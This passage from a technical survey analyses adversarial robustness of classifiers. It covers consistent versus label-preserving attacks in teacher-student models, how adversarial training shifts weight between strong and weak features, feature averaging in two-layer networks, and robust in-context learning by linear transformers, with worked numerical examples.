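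Suggala and colleagues prove that, under the usual definition, the trade-off disappears if the Bayes rule gives the same label to every point within a distance ε of an input. If the label can change within that distance, a large enough weight on adversarial error makes the best classifier differ from the Bayes rule. Gaussian inputs violate the condition at every budget ε, since some always lie within ε of the teacher's boundary. For CIFAR-10, they cite a user study suggesting that the condition fails at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the 8/255 common in experiments. They leave the question open for smaller budgets.

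An accurate classifier can still be fragile under the restricted definition. Suggala and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers that put small weights on irrelevant features. For example, suppose the Bayes rule's margin has mean 9 and standard deviation 3, and so an accuracy of 99.87%. Another classifier uses the same weights but adds a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 features of pure noise, and its accuracy is 99.78%. If an attacker moves every noise feature by 0.18 in the direction that lowers its margin, this classifier is wrong on 99.78% of inputs, while the Bayes rule's answers do not change.

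The distinction also matters for labeling altered training examples. Each example can keep its original label or, if a teacher is available, take the teacher's answer to the altered input. *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* (2021) describes both options and presents the teacher's answer as more accurate.

### The class-preserving error

In an appendix, Tanner and colleagues define a class-preserving error for their own model. The attacker must keep the teacher's score on the correct side of zero by at least γ, a margin that represents the teacher's confidence. Their calculation moves each input in the direction that lowers the student's margin fastest:

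- If the teacher's margin is already γ or less, the attacker leaves the input alone, and it counts as an error only if the student misclassifies it anyway.
- If the teacher's margin would stay above γ after a move of full length, the attacker uses the whole budget.
- Otherwise the attacker stops where the teacher's margin equals γ.

They then let γ shrink to zero. In their experiments, this error fell as the number of training examples grew and reached a lower value than the robust error. Their explanation is that the two boundaries nearly coincide when data are plentiful, so an attack that may not cross the teacher's boundary can hardly cross the student's.

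That explanation works for a fixed γ above zero. With equal variances and no label noise, their formula then gives an error that goes to zero as the student approaches the teacher. If γ shrinks to zero first, the attacker can move an input right up to the teacher's boundary, where even a tiny difference between the two boundaries can change the student's prediction. About half of the inputs within reach then end up on the wrong side of the student's boundary. With ε = 0.5, the error given by the formula levels off at 19%, half the perfect student's robust error. It drops to zero only if the student and teacher coincide exactly.

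### The condition for a consistent attack

Vilucchio and colleagues (ICML 2026) use a stricter constraint that avoids this jump. They call an attack that flips the student's answer consistent if it leaves the teacher's score unchanged, and inconsistent otherwise. For a linear teacher with weights w₀, a consistent change δ must satisfy w₀·δ = 0.

To see when such an attack exists, split the student's weights w into a multiple of w₀ and a part w⊥ orthogonal to w₀. A consistent change shifts the student's score by w·δ = w⊥·δ, because the part along w₀ contributes nothing. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this shift to ε‖w⊥‖₂. The attacker reaches the limit by moving along w⊥, which the constraint allows, and can choose the sign that pushes the score towards zero. A consistent attack on x therefore exists exactly when

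ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|.

Without the constraint, the left side would be ε‖w‖₂. For other norms, ‖w⊥‖₂ is replaced by the smallest dual norm of w − νw₀ over all real ν.

In the earlier example, the student w = (2, −1, 2) has a margin of 2 on the input x = (1, 1, 0.5). If the teacher is w₀ = (1, 0, 1), then w⊥ = (0, −1, 0), which has length 1. With ε = 0.5, a consistent ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by 0.5, while an unrestricted one lowers it by 1.5. A consistent ℓ∞ attack also lowers it by only 0.5, so it cannot flip the student's answer.

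The unrestricted ℓ∞ attack flipped the model's prediction by changing x to (0.5, 1.5, 0). This lowered the teacher's score from 1.5 to 0.5, so the attack is inconsistent even though the teacher's label is still +1.

As this example shows, requiring an attack to keep the teacher's score is stricter than requiring it to keep the label, so the error under consistent attacks is a lower bound on the error under label-preserving attacks. The ordinary robust error is an upper bound. These bounds can be far apart. With equal variances and ε = 0.5, consider a student whose weights are almost exactly the teacher's. An attacker who only has to keep the label, and may move the input in any direction, can make this student err on 25% of inputs, while consistent attacks cause almost no errors. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest, as an extension, allowing small changes in the teacher's score.

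### How often a consistent attack exists

For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the student's score is normal with some standard deviation σ, so the probability that a consistent ℓ2 attack exists is

2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖₂/σ) − 1.

If all features have variance 1 and the student's and teacher's scores have correlation c, the ratio ‖w⊥‖₂/σ is √(1 − c²). With c = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, a consistent attack exists for 17% of inputs and an unrestricted one for 38%.

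In high dimension, even a well-aligned student can be vulnerable to changes that are small compared with the input. Suppose inputs have 10,000 features and a typical length of 1, so each feature has variance 1/10,000, and let c = 0.99. A change of length 0.05 can shift the student's score by 0.71 standard deviations without altering the teacher's, which is enough to flip 52% of the student's answers. With a million features and the same c, a change of the same length can flip practically all of them.

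More data brings the student closer to the teacher but usually does not remove w⊥. When the teacher's weights come from a continuous distribution, even the best estimator has some error at any finite number of examples per dimension. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe consistent attacks as statistically irreducible under their assumptions. But they note that a student with enough examples may recover discrete or sparse weights exactly.

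A student's vulnerability also depends on which directions its error lies in. Vilucchio and colleagues compare two students at the same angle to the teacher on data whose variances follow a power law. The student whose error lies in low-variance directions is more vulnerable. Its w⊥ is as long as the other student's, so the attack is equally strong. But errors in low-variance directions add less to the spread of the score, so more inputs have small margins.

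### Consistent robust and boundary error

The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the student gets wrong under the worst change that keeps the teacher's score. The consistent boundary error counts only those it got right before the attack. Hence

0 ≤ consistent boundary error ≤ consistent robust error ≤ robust error,

and the consistent robust error is the standard error plus the consistent boundary error.

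Without label noise, a consistent attack does the same damage as an unrestricted attack with a smaller budget. For ℓ2 attacks, the smaller budget is the original multiplied by ‖w⊥‖₂/‖w‖₂. With equal variances and c = 0.9, this factor is 0.44, so a consistent attack with budget 0.5 does as much damage as an unrestricted one with budget 0.22.

The table compares the different errors for ε = 0.5, equal variances and no label noise.

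| Correlation c | Standard error | Consistent robust error | Class-preserving error, γ → 0 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 40.6% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 7.9% | 23.6% | 38.3% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 20.6% | 38.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |

The robust error barely changes as the student improves from c = 0.9 to c = 1, but the consistent robust error falls from 24.5% to zero.

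### Adversarial training and the amount of data

The existence condition suggests two ways to resist consistent attacks. A student can align better with the teacher, which mostly requires more data, or reduce the dual norm of w⊥. Adversarial training helps with the second because it penalises the dual norm of all the weights, which is an upper bound on the dual norm of w⊥.

Vilucchio and colleagues calculated the robust error and the consistent robust error of adversarially trained students in the proportional limit, choosing the training budget and ridge penalty to minimise each error separately. Both errors started from the same value and fell steadily as the number of examples per dimension increased, but the consistent robust error fell faster. Simulations in 500 dimensions agreed with the theory. Because the budget and penalty were optimised together, the results do not show how much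 of the improvement comes from adversarial training itself.

ℓ2 attacks did more damage than ℓ∞ attacks, even after Vilucchio and colleagues had scaled the budgets to allow for dimension. The formula for students trained against ℓ2 attacks explains the difference. The shift from an ℓ2 attack depends on the root mean square of the entries of w⊥, and the shift from an ℓ∞ attack on their mean absolute value. For Gaussian entries the second is only 0.80 times the first.

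### More features than necessary

Vilucchio and colleagues use a latent-variable model to study students with more weights than the teacher. The teacher computes the label from d hidden variables, while the student sees p features. When p exceeds d, the first d features are noisy copies of the hidden variables and the rest are pure noise. The attacker alters the hidden variables without changing the teacher's score. This doesn't affect the pure-noise features, so the attacker can't exploit the weight the student puts on them, though that weight makes the student's score noisier.

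With adversarial training, more examples lowered all three errors at every plotted p/d, but no single ratio was best for every amount of data. As p/n, the number of features per example, increased over the plotted range, the robust error and the consistent boundary error rose slightly. The consistent robust error fell, and fell faster with more examples per hidden variable. Extra features thus made correct answers slightly easier to overturn, but this effect was smaller than the reduction in standard error.

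Vilucchio and colleagues prove that this pattern reverses when p/n becomes extremely large, with the consistent robust error rising and the consistent boundary error falling. In this limit the correlation between the student's score and the teacher's goes to zero, so the student's standard error approaches 50%. For a rescaled budget of 0.5, the consistent robust error rises towards 69% and the consistent boundary error falls towards 19%. The latter falls because the student correctly classifies fewer of the inputs near its boundary before the attack. The proof covers the logistic loss and training against ℓ2 attacks, but the plots use training against ℓ∞ attacks.

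The trends over the moderate range also appeared in a nonlinear student. Vilucchio and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on data with 1,000 hidden variables and between 1,000 and 16,000 features. They searched for attacks using gradient steps and removed any component along the teacher's weights after each step. As the number of features grew, the robust and consistent boundary errors rose and the consistent robust error fell.

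On images of handwritten digits and shoes, the consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of examples. Measuring consistent errors requires a known teacher, so these experiments replaced the real labels with those of a linear classifier fitted to the images. The experiments therefore test the assumption of Gaussian inputs, but not whether a linear teacher is a good model of how people label images.

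### The trade-off in the block feature model

Consistent errors change how to interpret the trade-off with unlimited data. In the worked example with two blocks and a test budget of 0.5, the undefended student always agrees with the teacher, so its robust error of 53% comes entirely from how robust error is defined.

The uniform defence with r = 1 lowered the robust error to 34%, but it also turned the student away from the teacher, which gave the student a component w⊥. A consistent attack can now shift the student's score by 0.18 times the spread of that score, about half the 0.34 of an unrestricted attack. The 34% consists of 17 points of standard error, 8 points of consistent boundary error, and 9 points that require a change in the teacher's score. The first two parts, 25 points in total, are failures of the student. Some of the last 9 points may be too, since an attack can change the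 teacher's score without changing its label.

The defence therefore raises the consistent robust error from 0 to 25%. If the teacher's answer to the altered input is the true label, adversarial training only does harm here. If the attack cannot change the true label, the undefended student's 53% error consists of real mistakes, and the defence is worthwhile.

With limited data, adversarial training can help by either measure. A student trained without it then has some weight in directions orthogonal to the teacher, and Tanner and colleagues argue that adversarial training can defend these directions without reducing accuracy.

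### The true rule in the 2018 model

The 2018 model has no teacher, meaning no fixed rule that gives the true label of every input. The attack that makes the weak features resemble those of the other class is therefore consistent or inconsistent depending on which rule one takes as true.

Suppose the Bayes rule gives the true label. In the numerical example, its score is 2.94 x₁ plus 600 times the average of the weak features. A consistent attack on the average-only classifier must keep this score constant, so lowering the average requires raising x₁. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, x₁ can rise by at most 0.06, so the average can fall by only 0.0003. Without the constraint, it could fall by 0.06. Almost all of this classifier's fragility therefore comes from inconsistent attacks.

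Suppose that the sign of x₁ is the true label and the weak features are only correlated with it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses a true rule of this kind in a related model, where changes of order 1/√d cannot alter the true label but can reduce a classifier's agreement with it to zero. In the numerical example, a classifier that uses the average of the weak features agrees with the sign of x₁ on 94.9% of inputs. Moving every weak feature by 0.06 against x₁ reduces this to 0.1%. The true label is unchanged, so the attack is consistent and the classifier is wrong on the other 99.9%. This rule also creates no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because a classifier that uses only x₁ is always right, with or without the attack.

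## Neural networks and transformers on data with strong and weak features

The formulas for the 2018 model and the block feature model describe linear classifiers at the minimum of a convex loss. A neural network's loss is not convex, so several very different networks can fit the same data equally well, and the path of gradient descent determines which one training produces. On some data, standard training of networks and transformers favours weak features and adversarial training favours strong ones, as with the linear classifiers. But a network can also be vulnerable to adversarial attacks because gradient descent has merged several strong features into a weak one, or because the network has too many random parameters or was trained on too few examples.

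### Weak features that a network learns first

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study inputs made of patches, like an image cut into small squares. Each class has one strong and one weak feature, both fixed vectors of length 1, and all these vectors lie along different coordinate axes. Every patch of an input contains Gaussian noise plus either α times the strong feature of its class or β times the weak one. Two assumptions distinguish the features:

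- α is much larger than β and than the ℓ∞ budget, while the budget is about the size of β. An attacker can therefore erase a weak feature from a patch but not a strong one.
- The weak patches are so numerous that the sum of β³ over them far exceeds the sum of α³ over the strong patches.

In a photograph of a cat, the ears might fill a few strong patches and the texture of the fur many weak ones.

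The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses for each class. Its activation function grows cubically for small inputs and linearly for large ones. A network can bring the standard loss close to zero by using only strong features, which makes it robust to almost every attack, or only weak features, which leaves it vulnerable to almost every attack. The standard loss therefore does not favor the robust network.

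Gradient descent learns the strong and weak features at different speeds. Let A be a filter's weight on the strong feature and B its weight on the weak one. Early in training, each step raises A by an amount proportional to A² times the sum of α³ over the strong patches, and B by an amount proportional to B² times the sum of β³ over the weak patches. In a simulation by Li and Li, each input had one strong patch with α = 2 and 15 weak patches with β = 1, so the sums were 8 and 15. This kind of growth starts slowly and then accelerates sharply. If A and B start out equal, A has only about doubled by the time B becomes very large. The network then fits the training data, the gradient almost vanishes and A stops growing.

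Li and Li prove that, when the patches have enough dimensions, standard training produces a network with almost perfect standard accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The attack in the proof replaces the weak feature in each weak patch with the weak feature of another class, chosen at random. Like the attack in the 2018 model, it does not depend on the classifier's weights.

The result depends on the second assumption. If α were 3 in the simulation, the sum for the strong patch would be 27, and by the same growth rule the network would learn the strong feature first.

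Adversarial training stops B from growing. Li and Li analyse a version that finds each attack with a single gradient step. At first the network's gradients are tiny, so the attacks are too, and the network learns the weak features as before. Once B is large enough, the attack cancels the weak feature in every patch, and the network stops learning from it. The attack can remove at most a share ε/α of the strong feature, which is 60% for the simulation's budget of 1.2. A therefore still grows at no less than 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its normal rate, and eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, the network reached perfect standard accuracy while its robust accuracy was still zero, and its robust accuracy began to rise only after about 150 passes through the data.

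The theorem for adversarial training shows almost perfect robust accuracy, and therefore almost perfect standard accuracy. Standard training still prefers weak features in the patch model, but there is no trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. In the 2018 model, an accurate classifier needs the weak features because the strong one is sometimes wrong. In the patch model, the strong features are sufficient, and standard training relies on weak ones only because it learns them sooner. Li and Li saw a similar shift from weak to strong features in networks trained on three image datasets, but their proofs cover only two-layer networks and one-step attacks.

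### Exact learning curves for adversarial training

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) follows adversarial training step by step for simpler models, whose predictions depend on one weighted sum of the input features. These include linear and logistic regression but not neural networks. The data come from one or two Gaussian classes. Stochastic gradient descent uses each example once and computes the worst ℓ2 attack on it exactly. As the dimension and the number of steps grow in proportion, the learning curves approach the solution of a system of differential equations.

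For least-squares regression on a single Gaussian class, each step resembles a step of ridge regression whose penalty changes during training. Let q be the length of the weight vector divided by the root-mean-square prediction error. At budget ε, the penalty is

(ε² + 0.80 ε/q)/(1 + 0.80 εq),

where 0.80 stands for √(2/π). If q converges, the penalty also converges to some value s, and the weight in a direction with variance ψ ends up at ψ/(ψ + s) times its true value. This is the shrinkage that the block feature model predicts for a uniform defence. The preference for high-variance directions therefore also appears when stochastic gradient descent does the training. Sabelli assumes that q converges and supports this with simulations.

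The formulas also show how large a budget has to be before it changes the weights. Take the two blocks from the earlier worked example, with variances 4 and 1/4 and average squared teacher weights 1/4 and 4, and let the labels be the teacher's scores without noise. For a very small learning rate, Sabelli's formulas imply the following:

| Training budget | Weights on the block with variance 4 | Weights on the block with variance 1/4 |
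|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.41 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.74 | 80% of the true weights | 20% of the true weights |
| 1.83 or more | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial training also makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant rate always brings the weights closer to the optimum, but Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this under attack. Even with the most robust weights, the model makes errors on individual attacked examples, so the next step moves the weights away from the optimum.

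### Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

A transformer, the network design behind most language models, can learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) asks whether a transformer adversarially trained once can classify robustly in tasks it has never seen.

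Each task has two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and covariance matrix Σ. All tasks share the same μ and Σ, but each applies a different random rotation to the data. The prompt contains N labelled, unaltered examples and one query, which the attacker can change by up to a fixed ℓ2 distance smaller than the length of μ. The theory covers transformers with linear attention, a simplified form of standard attention.

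If the features are independent before the rotation, the most robust classifier gives a feature with mean μᵢ and variance sᵢ the weight

μᵢ/(sᵢ + τ),

where τ is zero without an attack and rises with the budget. Compared with the most accurate classifier, this multiplies each weight by sᵢ/(sᵢ + τ), which is the same shrinkage again.

Kumano proves that an adversarially trained transformer with enough layers approaches this classifier in every task of the family. The gap in robust error is at most of order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks. The theorem assumes that training finds the global minimum of the loss. A separate result shows that gradient descent in continuous time can reach this minimum, but only for a two-layer transformer with a single trainable matrix and simple covariance matrices.

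### When adversarial training lowers standard accuracy

The number of layers that is enough for the theorem is called r. For independent features, r is the number of different variances among the features whose means differ between the classes. In general, it is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ for which μ has a component in the corresponding eigenspace. (The r in the block model's weight formula was a different quantity, whose role τ plays here.) Some examples:

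- If every feature has variance 1, then r = 1, however much the means differ.
- If some informative features have variance 4 and others 1/4, then r = 2.
- If the features with variance 1/4 have mean zero in both classes, then r = 1, because they carry no information about the label.

In Kumano's construction, one layer can produce weights proportional to μ, and each further layer adds a term with one more factor of Σ. If the variances sᵢ take r different values, matching the weights μᵢ/(sᵢ + τ) requires r terms.

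The same number, r, determines whether there is a trade-off. With unlimited tasks and examples, adversarial training leaves standard accuracy unchanged if r = 1 and lowers it if r is at least 2. Standard training gives the most robust classifier if r = 1, but not if r is at least 2 and there is an attack. Both results follow from the factor sᵢ/(sᵢ + τ), which changes the direction of the weight vector only if the informative features differ in variance.

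This matches the contrast between one block and two blocks in the block feature model, but here the model is a transformer and the data have no teacher. In both models, only features that carry information count. The correspondence requires a uniform defence, because a defence proportional to the covariance matrix has no effect in the block model, however many blocks there are.

r indicates whether adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, but not by how much. If two features both have mean 1 and their variances are 1 and 1.1, then r = 2, yet the loss is at most about 0.02 percentage points at any budget. It is much larger in the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, where feature 1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and feature 2 has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the classifiers compare as follows.

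| Classifier | Weight on feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (standard training) | 20 | 98.7% | 67.2% |
| Most robust (adversarial training, two layers) | 2.1 | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| Weights proportional to the means (one layer) | 0.2 | 85.1% | 79.8% |

The one-layer classifier is more robust than the most accurate one, but it ignores the variances and so gives feature 2 too little weight.

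Kumano and colleagues studied one-layer transformers in an earlier paper from 2026. As Kumano describes it, that paper allowed only two feature sizes, one large and one small, and imposed strong conditions on the covariance. It bounded the average margin under attack, which does not in general determine robust accuracy. The later analysis allows any number of feature sizes and gives the robust error itself, but assumes Gaussian data.

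In simulations with 100 dimensions and r = 10, an adversarially trained transformer with ten layers essentially reached the lowest possible robust error. One with two layers came close, so r layers are sufficient but not always necessary in practice. A ten-layer transformer with standard training had a robust error far above the minimum.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention to tell pairs of image classes apart, and tested them on classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These changes are in the direction the theory predicts for r of at least 2, but they do not show that unequal variances are the cause.

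### Labels that depend on a few hidden directions

Robust prediction can rely on the same features as accurate prediction. In *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025) consider regression problems in which the output depends on the input through only a few directions, plus noise. They prove that, under ℓ2 attacks and the squared loss, some optimal robust predictor uses only these directions.

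The proof takes any predictor and averages its predictions over all directions except the relevant ones, so attacks along the averaged directions have no effect. Attacks along the relevant directions do no more damage than before, because the averaging removes only variation unrelated to the output. The proof requires the output and the relevant directions to be independent of the other directions.

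The block feature model lacks this independence. Suppose each of the two blocks in the worked example has one feature, with variances 4 and 1/4 and teacher weights 1/2 and 2. The teacher's score depends only on the input's component along one direction, but that component has a correlation of 0.66 with the component at right angles to it. The adversarially trained student turns away from the teacher's direction because it can use the second component to predict the score while reducing its exposure to attack. If all variances are equal, the correlation is zero and turning away gives the student no advantage.

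The 2018 model satisfies the independence condition because its label depends on the strong feature x₁ and the pooled weak feature z, and every other combination of the weak features is pure noise. The theorem therefore implies that a predictor can be optimally robust to ℓ2 attacks using x₁ and z alone. It does not specify how much weight each should get, and z can be harder to override than x₁ under ℓ2 attacks. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues do not assume a division into strong and weak features. They leave ℓ∞ attacks, the usual choice for the 2018 model, as an open problem.

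The theorem suggests training a two-layer network in two stages. Standard training of the first layer finds the relevant directions, and adversarial training of the second layer then learns how to use them. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for the second stage does not depend on the input dimension. Without further restrictions on the predictor, however, their bound grows exponentially with the number of relevant directions.

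They also tested the idea on Gaussian inputs with 100 dimensions and one relevant direction. Networks whose first layer came from standard training reached a lower robust error than networks trained adversarially in all layers from the start. Since every training step used new examples, a small training set cannot explain the difference. Adversarial training of the first layer may therefore be a poor way to find the relevant directions.

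### A random first layer

A network with a random, fixed first layer cannot adapt that layer to the relevant directions. Hassani and Javanmard (2024), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study regression with these random features models, where adversarial training adjusts only the second layer. They derive an exact formula for the robust error when the numbers of examples, input dimensions and trained weights grow in proportion. They show that having many more trained weights than examples can increase the robust error, even with adversarial training.

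D'Ascoli and colleagues had found that, without an attacker, the test error of random features models peaks and then falls again as parameters are added. Extra parameters can thus increase robust error without harming standard error. This fragility comes from the size of the model and does not require the data to contain separate strong and weak features.

The result is compatible with earlier work, cited by Li and Li, which suggests that networks need many parameters to be robust. That work concerns which networks can be robust, whereas Hassani and Javanmard calculate what one training method achieves with a random first layer. A larger network can allow a robust solution that training does not find.

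### Strong features merged into a fragile average

Gradient descent can also produce a fragile network from data with only strong features. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs that form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres are orthogonal vectors of length √d, and each input is a centre plus standard Gaussian noise. About half the clusters have the label +1 and the rest have −1.

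A two-layer network can withstand ℓ2 attacks of length proportional to √d on these data if it has one hidden unit for each cluster, which responds only to inputs from that cluster. But gradient descent doesn't find such a network. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that every hidden unit that pushes the output towards +1 ends up with weights close to a multiple of the average of the centres of all the positive clusters, and likewise for −1. The resulting network has almost perfect standard accuracy, but attacks of length proportional to √(d/k) reduce its accuracy to almost zero.

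The factor √k can be illustrated with the setup of one of their simulations, which has 3,072 dimensions and five clusters of each label. An input from a positive cluster matches only one of the five centres in the positive average, but an attacker can move it slightly away from all five positive centres and towards all five negative ones at once. These ten small changes add up in the averaging network, and a total length of about √(3,072/10), or 17.5, is enough to change the answer. By comparison, the midpoint between two cluster centres is 39 away from each of them. With more clusters, the distance between centres stays the same but the averaging network becomes easier to fool.

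The averaging occurs because every hidden unit that pushes the output toward +1 responds to all the positive training examples after the first training step. The loss stays nearly equal across examples, so each positive cluster contributes about equally to the unit's weights. The proof requires small initial weights, a fixed second layer and a dimension much larger than the number of clusters.

In the 2018 model, combining many weak features gives an accurate but fragile score. With clustered data, each cluster centre is a strong feature, and only the average of the centres is weak. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for these data, so the trade-off is not inherent in them. The fragility arises because gradient descent tends to average the centres.

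More detailed labels can prevent the averaging without adversarial training. Li, Pan and colleagues trained a network to predict each input's cluster, then merged its predictions into the two original classes. They prove that gradient descent aligns each hidden unit with a single cluster centre, and that the merged classifier withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d.

Detailed labels alone do not guarantee robustness. A network that adds the sum of all centres with the same label to each unit's weights also identifies the clusters almost perfectly, but it is as fragile as the averaging network. Robustness therefore also depends on gradient descent, which reaches the robust solution with cluster labels and the fragile one with two labels. Deep networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 were also more robust to ℓ2 attacks when they learned ten classes that were merged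 into two only after training.

### Too few examples in the prompt

Even when all features have the same variance, a transformer can be accurate but not robust because its prompt contains too few examples. Kumano considers class means whose length is proportional to √d and an attack budget that is smaller than this length by a constant. To come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, a transformer then needs one example for standard accuracy but a number proportional to √d for robust accuracy. The gap is the same in the Gaussian model that Cagnetta and colleagues describe.

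A classifier that averages the examples, each multiplied by its label, shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features with variance 1, the class mean has length 100, and the ℓ2 budget is 98.

| Examples in the prompt | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 0.4% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 93.4% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 97.4% |

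With one example, the estimated direction is about 45 degrees from the true one. The average margin is still 71 standard deviations, which is ample without an attack but not enough against a budget of 98. The classifier needs a nearly exact direction to be robust here only because the attack cancels almost the whole class mean. With a budget of 50, one example would be enough.
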